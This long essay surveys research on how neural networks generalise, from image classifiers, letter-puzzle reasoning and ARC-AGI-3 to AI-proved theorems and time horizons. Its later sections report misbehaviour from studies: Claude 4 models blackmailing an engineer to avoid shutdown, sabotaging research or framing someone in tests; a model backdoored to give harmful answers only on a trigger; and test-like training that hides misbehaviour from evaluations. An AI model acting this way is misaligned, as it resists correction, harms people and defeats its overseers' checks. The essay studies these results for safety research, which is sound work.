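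The pattern did not hold on microscope slides of breast cancer tissue from a hospital that had supplied none of the training slides. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. The pattern also weakened when the researchers added a common kind of random noise to pictures, and when they divided the wildlife photographs differently. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the relation can reverse, so that the models with the best scores in familiar conditions do worst in new ones. This can happen when some training labels are wrong and the data contain many irrelevant features, since a network can use those features to fit the wrong labels.

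A zoologist choosing between two networks for a new set of cameras should therefore usually pick the one that is more accurate on the old cameras. A hospital that chose a network the same way could end up with one that does no better than chance on its own images. Miller and colleagues could tell these cases apart only because they had labelled pictures from the new settings.

### Step-by-step reasoning on strings of letters

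Language models usually do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps before answering, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. In 2025 people argued about whether this ability extends to problems unlike those in training. Nobody outside the companies that make the leading models knows what those models were trained on, so Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch on a task they controlled completely.

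The models had to transform short strings of letters using two operations. "Shift" replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Move" takes the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model had to write both the intermediate and final strings. The table gives an example of each condition and the percentage of responses that were entirely correct.

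| Operations in training | Operations in the test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shift twice | Shift twice | 100% |
| Shift twice; shift then move; move then shift | Move twice | 0.01% |
| Shift twice | Shift then move | 0% |
| Shift twice | Move twice | 0% |

The second row is the most striking, because those models had practised both operations and only had to combine them in a new way. They wrote the reasoning correctly but nearly always gave a wrong final answer. Shifting and moving APPLE gives CCYRN in either order. Models that had practised only one order made the opposite error when asked for the other, giving the right final answer but the wrong intermediate string, so a person who read only their answers would have thought they could do the task.

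Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, often by adding or dropping letters to reach four. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution.

The experiment is well controlled, but it doesn't support such a broad conclusion. When a model has only ever seen three combinations of two operations, little in its training leads it to treat the operations as separate parts. The networks that failed on "jump twice" had similarly narrow training, and more varied training largely fixed the problem. Zhao and colleagues also found that their models quickly learned the missing combination when it made up about 0.015% of the further training data. They also prove an upper bound on the error in new conditions, but an upper bound can't show that a model must fail.

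Two much larger language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, showed similar trends after further training on the letter task. But the researchers acknowledge that an artificial task may miss much of the variety of ordinary language. They also can't measure how far a question is from a commercial model's secret training data.

### Disks, boats and "The Illusion of Thinking"

The more famous dispute of 2025 was about commercial models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested them on puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

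Researchers at Apple tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles of increasing size. Each model had 25 attempts at each size and could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this drop began at seven or eight disks. Near the sizes where they began to fail, the models also wrote less reasoning, even though they were well below the token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

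*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, objected that the test was unfair. Some models' answers had stopped early, with a note that they were being kept short. Lawsen instead asked for a program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Several models nearly always produced a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials.

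Lawsen also found that Shojaee and colleagues had mistakenly marked the models wrong for failing to solve impossible versions of another puzzle, River Crossing. In this puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution.

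The Apple researchers dropped the impossible puzzles from a revised version of "The Illusion of Thinking" but kept the conclusion. Most of the models had already failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. Output limits also couldn't explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens a move, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, far below the 64,000 allowed. The first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. The researchers also dismissed Lawsen's test, which asked models to write a program that solves the puzzle, because standard solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data.

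Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing, it did far better than the earlier models. It solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four, and had little trouble with three pairs when the boat held two. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat that held three were the hardest, because very few sequences of moves solve them.

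Each side was right about one of the puzzles. The models did fail on the Tower of Hanoi, but this is weak evidence about how they handle unfamiliar problems, because the puzzle appears in many textbooks and the models could state the method. They had trouble carrying it out for hundreds of moves without a mistake. River Crossing was a better test of planning, and a different model from the same year had already solved the three-pair version that the others failed.

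### From half a per cent to nearly all of ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to be unfamiliar and published the first set in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People found most of the puzzles easy, but language models could solve almost none until reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

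The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, and about 500 members of the public tried them before launch. At launch, the best leading model scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in Research & Development World. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models in May 2026.

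By September a model had nearly solved the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% under the standard conditions, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With OpenAI's own software, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, it scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. The number of actions matters because a program that won by trying everything would need far more than a person.

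GPT-6 Astra's notes contained rules and plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meaning that it should lengthen one coloured mechanism and then shorten another. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a separate program for each game, including one that predicted where the guards in a maze would walk. The trained network wrote rules that a person can read, for games whose rules nobody had explained to it, although critics of deep learning have long said that people should supply explicit rules.

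The organisation that runs the test doesn't think solving it proves a model can learn whatever a person can. The games are short and self-contained, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Anyone can play the public examples, so developers could have trained their models on similar games. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have been trained on this kind of puzzle, even though the particular puzzles in the test were new to it.

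### New theorems

Problems that nobody has solved are a stronger test. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least ten years. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) puts the computing cost at under $2,000 per problem. According to OpenAI's statement, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people used the same model to write up the arguments, and the model then translated them into Lean, so checking them doesn't require trusting the model.

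In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis. The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A simple method takes a number of steps proportional to n², where n is the length of the list. The hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 2, and computer scientists had relied on it to argue that many other problems are hard. An internal Anthropic model found the original proof that the hypothesis is false, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. Their method has an exponent of 1.9992. Even ignoring all overheads, that saves less than 2% of the steps for a billion numbers, so the method is useless in practice. But the proof is evidence that the model could do more than repeat its training text, because a model limited to that would have repeated the hypothesis instead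 of refuting it.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with internal Claude models.

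djbinder found no sign that AI is only good at searching for counterexamples, which would take less insight than a proof. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

Some solutions to open problems are old. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects the problems left by Paul Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but in some cases people had only found a proof published years earlier. A model trained on those earlier papers could do the same. Finding an old proof can't explain the refutation of a hypothesis that specialists were still using, or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which thousands of people had been watching for.

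It is harder to say how much faster mathematics now advances. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) that AI had probably sped up discovery but that the value of the extra work was hard to measure. In some fields, submissions to the preprint server arXiv had doubled in under a year.

### What "outside the distribution" means for a large model

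These results are all consistent with the view that networks only recombine what they have seen, because the new proofs use ordinary logic and mostly known techniques, and the models' training data covered both. But if recombination can prove the Riemann hypothesis, calling it recombination doesn't make it a weakness. Zhao and colleagues' models failed because they couldn't combine two operations they had learned. The leading models of 2026 can evidently combine what they have learned in at least one very demanding subject, mathematics.

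The phrase "outside the training distribution" has also become hard to apply. In the experiments with strings of letters, the researchers chose the training examples, so it is clear which problems were outside. Developers of large models have trained them on most of the text they could get and then on a huge number of practice problems, and they seldom publish either. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models did badly on River Crossing because few examples of it are online, but they could not check.

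Whether a problem counts as outside the training data depends on how closely it has to match that data. If it has to match word for word, almost every long e-mail is outside, yet models have handled e-mails easily for years. Hardly anything is outside if a problem's elements only have to appear somewhere in the data, and the distinction then no longer helps to predict where a model will fail.

To judge whether a model will handle an unfamiliar problem, it helps to ask what its success depends on and whether that still holds in the new case. Mathematics is unusually favourable because a valid step of logic is valid in every proof, however new. Developers can also have a program check a model's answers, so they can train it on as many problems as they can generate. A model that plans a research project for an organisation has to guess what the staff would find interesting, which may depend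 on conversations that nobody wrote down. This task may be further from the model's training than proving a theorem, even though it sounds far more ordinary.

### Ordinary work at a research group

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tried to hand his job over to AI, but it failed every task. Epoch later tested AI models on its staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the marks.

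*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) extended the test to newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

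The exact scores shouldn't carry much weight, because they come from one small organisation with demanding standards and its own staff as judges, but the contrast with mathematics is still informative. By November models from the same companies had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, yet none of the six could plan a project well enough for an employer who planned such projects every month. The gap between the two leading models also shows that a benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well a model will do a job. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the unfamiliar games, but OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for it on another test of fairly ordinary work, using a computer for everyday tasks.

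### Tasks measured in hours

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and then has the model attempt the same ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR then fits a curve giving the model's chance of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

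In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation. Such fast progress is strong evidence against the view that the collapses of 2025 showed a permanent limit.

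A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of success are inversely proportional to the length of the task. The model's odds would then be four to one (80%) on tasks of 6 hours 45 minutes, and 99 to one (99%) on tasks of about 16 minutes. A company that could tolerate only one failure in a hundred could use the model only for tasks of about 16 minutes or less.

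METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, an accurate figure would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort it. METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow at a similar rate to the others, which seems plausible but is an extrapolation. Even the 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable parameters. A model that gets better at the hardest tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon (METR 2026).

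A program can also usually check whether the result of these tasks passes. But a colleague might still reject code that passes every test, and METR found that the agents scored much lower when people judged the work as a whole.

### The best result and the usual result

In 2025 METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* observed that agents seemed to fail less from lack of knowledge than from trouble stringing many steps together. Even a low error rate can make a long task likely to fail. If a system gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result, its chance of finishing correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish correctly 99% of the time, it would have to make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

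If the same system tries the whole task ten times, with a checker that recognises a correct result, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.63¹⁰, or about 99%. Someone asking whether the system can do the task will conclude that it can, even though its first attempt fails nearly two times in three.

Real mistakes are rarely independent. An agent that repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes cuts a 1% error rate per step to 0.1%, which raises its chance of finishing 100 steps to about 90%. But a system that misunderstands the task will get it wrong on every attempt, so trying again is useless. A success rate of 50% could mean that a model completes every task half the time, or that it always completes half the tasks and never the rest. Shojaee and colleagues' results also don't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer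 than 50 with twelve, although each move follows the same rules.

A mathematical result needs only one successful attempt. Willison noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. In a comment published by Understanding AI in August, the writer guessed that the model had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried, and noted that AI had by then solved 3 of the 50 open problems in a public collection. Both rates are now out of date. But even a 1% success rate would be very useful in mathematics, because a failed attempt costs little and a correct proof stays correct.

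Being able to recognise the failures helps a great deal. In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems at once, and within a day it had withdrawn three and revised 14 (Grossman, 2026, *Mathslopapocalypse*). Mathematicians can wait for such corrections or for a proof checker, but a patient whose scan the network has misread may not find out until the cancer has spread.

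## Does trained behaviour carry over to new situations?

A network may fail at its task in new conditions, for example by misreading a scan. A system can also keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal. This can do more harm, because a capable system pursues the wrong goal much more effectively than a less capable one.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that earns points. The researchers trained a network by reinforcement learning on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The network still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally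 ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their network on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because a player often runs into the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues think the network probably gained the other 3.63 percentage points by avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the network jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

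The scoring was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, so "go right" worked as a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a loss of ability.

They also tested which wrong goal the network had learned. When they made the end wall permeable, the network ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so it was heading right rather than towards the wall. Another part of the system, called the critic, estimates how many points will follow from what is on the screen. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, although they were trained on the same levels.

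Langosco and colleagues tell a wrong goal from a malfunction by testing whether a path is better explained by seeking some goal or by fixed reactions to whatever is nearby. They tried this on simulated paths across a grid. Paths to the place where the goal used to be were typically about eight million times more probable under the goal-seeking explanation. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route were about 20 times more probable under the fixed-reaction explanation.

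Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment, a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level. But in a maze game, where the network had to reach a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over a large area before the network stopped relying on location. They found out how much variety each game needed by running the experiments.

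Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair the network after training, using a method their company owns. The method compared pictures from 50 new levels with the training levels and produced two candidate goals. A person could pick the right goal from a pair of pictures. After more training towards that goal, the network got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The repair required the new levels and a person's answer to one question, but no new points.

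### Soares and Yudkowsky's argument

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect a failure of this kind with much higher stakes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like present methods, would pursue goals nobody intended and kill everyone in the process. The leaders of MIRI's research put the probability of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene. Their argument has four main premises:

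1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so they can't choose a system's goals.
2. The companies are at the stage of the alchemists. They have confident plans but no science to base them on.
3. Goals that look right in training won't hold once the system is far more capable.
4. There will be no second attempt, because a failure at that point would kill the people who could have learned from it.

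Few critics dispute that AI is grown. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Soares says that people understand the process that adjusts the numbers, but not why the resulting machine can hold a conversation. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* accepts this premise, but argues that if some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, a superintelligence couldn't fully predict biology, wars or elections either. It would have to run slow experiments like everyone else, and people could ask other AI systems for help against it.

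In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, Collier replies that it matters what AI grows from. The leading models learn from human writing, and their misbehaviour so far has been familiar, such as flattery that keeps users coming back. Collier also points out that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he expected people to write AI by hand. That suggests the premise that AI is grown matters less to the argument than its place in the book implies. The premise explains why nobody can look up a system's goals, but it doesn't show that the goals are bad.

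The book's eleventh chapter, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", takes its title from the comparison with alchemists. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky discuss Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk wanted Grok to seek the truth, but it called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Soares and Yudkowsky don't think the companies have better plans in private. As a comparison, they note that banks also employ experts, yet in 2025 still required passwords full of symbols, eight years after the man who wrote the official advice apologised for it.

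Collier replies that real alchemical texts were "painfully specific and process oriented", much as Principe found, and that the dispute is really about how AI will progress. Grok is still good evidence for the narrower point that a company could not foresee how one sentence of instructions would change its product.

Soares and Yudkowsky argue by analogy with evolution that trained goals won't carry over to new situations. Our ancestors' tastes led them to healthy food on the savannah, but the same tastes lead people with modern technology to Oreos. In CoinRun, too, a substitute goal matched the real one until conditions changed.

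Critics reply that training has generalised quite well. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for a jealous outburst at a journalist. Collier observes that by September 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and such open hostility had become extremely rare. Anyone who counts Sydney's outburst as evidence against training should count the later rarity of such outbursts in its favour. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on parables where it needs evidence, though the three founded an AI company and are hardly neutral. A participant in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* objects that, to justify its title, the book would have to show that present methods must fail, but its arguments show only that they might.

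I think that last objection is right, one might say, and Soares and Yudkowsky would still have an answer to Collier.

All those polite conversations took place in conditions much like the ones developers trained for, so they are weak evidence of how a system would behave with options that no earlier system had. In the same way, thousands of successful runs in CoinRun were weak evidence of what the network would do when the coin was in the middle of the level. But networks can also learn the right goal. When training included a few varied levels, the CoinRun network learned it and applied it more widely than its training required.

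### Is there only one attempt?

Engineers usually learn by building something, watching it fail and improving the next one. Soares and Yudkowsky think this will stop working with AI. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they separate the time before an AI could kill everyone from the time after. They argue that developers can study AI systems only in the first period, and that applying the lessons in the second means relying on an "untested theory of how minds change".

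Collier thinks this requires a sudden jump in ability, and that the book barely defends that assumption. If progress is continuous, each system will differ only a little from the one before, and developers will have many attempts. Yudkowsky denies that the argument depends on a jump. Boaz Barak, in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, adds that the book describes accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came back. He sees no sign of a single fatal threshold in experience with AI so far. A commenter replied that even if people move gradually from failures they can learn from to failures that kill them, their methods still have to work once failure is fatal.

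Continuous progress helps if the faults of a dangerous system show up in weaker ones. It helps much less if a system behaves well only when misbehaving would fail, because its record would look the same as a trustworthy system's. The steamboat inspectors could test a boiler at one and a half times its working pressure, but developers can't safely test a system by giving it more power over people than it will have in use. Lawfare's review lists the difficulty of alignment as one of three questions the book leaves open, which seems fair. The argument gives a good reason not to assume that good behaviour will carry over, but it doesn't justify a probability above 90%.

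### Insecure code and harmful answers

Experiments on language models show that training can carry over much further than intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to programming requests with insecure code, without disclosing the security holes. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The harmful answers included recommending dangerous acts and saying that AI should enslave humanity.

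In a comparison, the training examples contained equally insecure code, but the users said they needed it for a class on computer security. A model trained on those examples gave almost no harmful answers elsewhere. So the cause was what writing the code implied about the assistant, not the code itself. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. That model gave harmful answers mostly when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about it could easily have judged the model safe.

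Later in 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, partly explained the effect. The paper compared models' activations before and after such training and found that one feature had become much more active. In ordinary text, this feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it made an affected model give fewer. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the damage. On this account, the model had already learned from its pre-training text how a malicious character talks, and training on insecure code made it act like one.

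Why doesn't the model just learn to write bad code and otherwise stay the same? Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied this in models trained on bad medical advice. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to behave badly in general, which fitted the examples with smaller changes to the weights. This tendency is an inductive bias, like those that determine whether a model fits data with a sine or a polynomial.

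### Training on reasons

By contrast, Anthropic's training in good behaviour didn't carry over far enough. In one fictional test, a Claude model learns from a company's e-mails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats, while the test had the model acting on its own with software tools. In their view, the model lacked guidance for this situation, so it acted as its pre-training text had taught it to expect an AI to act in a dramatic story. It also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

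Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in situations like the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
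| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice was the least like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only talked about it. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests, and led to better results on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Training on cases like the test can therefore stop the test from detecting misbehaviour that still occurs elsewhere.

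The unfamiliar setting wasn't enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that the reasons lowered the rate, though the comparison in the table suggests they did.

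These results also don't settle how well such training usually carries over. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that good behaviour can spread, which is compatible with Lindsey's claim because they didn't show that it usually does. They worked mostly on older and smaller models and say that a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere.

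### Are written principles explicit knowledge?

By the definition used for symbolic AI, a constitution is explicit knowledge, but what a model learns from it is not. People can read, dispute and amend the document, which seems to be what critics of deep learning have been asking for. But the experiments used it as training text, so if Anthropic deletes a sentence, the model's weights won't change until somebody trains it again. Nobody can point to the weights that hold the sentence, either.

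Reasons may still be unusually informative training data. Suppose the examples fit two rules equally well, a broad one, "don't coerce people", and a narrow one, "don't use embarrassing e-mails against engineers". Ten thousand refusals to blackmail an engineer can't distinguish the two, because both rules predict every refusal. But if an explanation for refusing is ten times as likely under the broad rule, three independent explanations of that kind favour the broad rule by 1,000 to 1. Gradient descent doesn't literally calculate these odds, but this could be why a few million tokens of reasoned advice had such a large effect. It would also fit the insecure code result, where the users' mention of a class supplied an innocent reason.

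A model can also learn to state a principle without following it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1 when adding but actually used another method. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this after training models on documents about the constitution. Models that recalled its contents better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had done more than memorise it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on constitutions that differ in one clause, then see whether they act differently in situations far from their training where only that clause matters.

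Developers can also put principles in the instructions that a model receives each time it runs. This is closer to explicit knowledge, because editing the text changes the input immediately. But the model still learns how to interpret the text through training, as xAI found with Grok, and no checker rejects actions that break a principle, whereas Lean rejects invalid proof steps.

### Predicting conduct before release

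In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users to an extreme degree and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had tested the update, but according to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the problem became apparent only when users reported it. Scaling laws can forecast a model's average loss, but they would not have predicted this behaviour.

A theory of how trained behaviour carries over would have to predict which of the many behaviours that fit the training data a network will learn, and how widely it will apply them. For CoinRun, it would have to predict from the training levels that the network will learn to run right, and that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels will mostly prevent this. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to prefer substitute goals that are simpler than the real one or that bring rewards more often. This indicates which wrong goals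 a network is likely to learn, but it can't yet predict the 2% figure. For a language model, the theory would have to predict that training it to write insecure code will give it a generally bad character when nobody gives a reason for the code, and that training it to refuse to blackmail engineers may not affect its behaviour in other situations at all.

A theory of how trained behaviour carries over could be useful without predicting every sentence a model writes. An engineer can say what pressure a boiler will bear without knowing where each crack will form, and a developer could likewise use a reliable upper limit on how often a model will deceive its users under stated kinds of change. Measurements inside the model could help. Wang and colleagues were able to use a feature they found to tell which models the harmful training had affected. A developer would have to run this check after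 training, but could still do so before release.

Researchers could test such a theory by publishing its forecasts before they train each new model, including forecasts of failures nobody has seen yet. They would do badly on this test with what they know today. Betley and colleagues weren't looking for the result they found, and Kutasov and colleagues say that gaps in their understanding limit how well they can predict what their methods will do in new settings.

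Soares and Yudkowsky could still object that every successful forecast would be about a system too weak to be dangerous. A theory can't remove that difficulty, since Newton's mechanics passed two centuries of tests at low speeds but is inaccurate near the speed of light. But a theory would have explicit assumptions about how networks learn, so developers could check whether a more capable system still meets them before relying on it.
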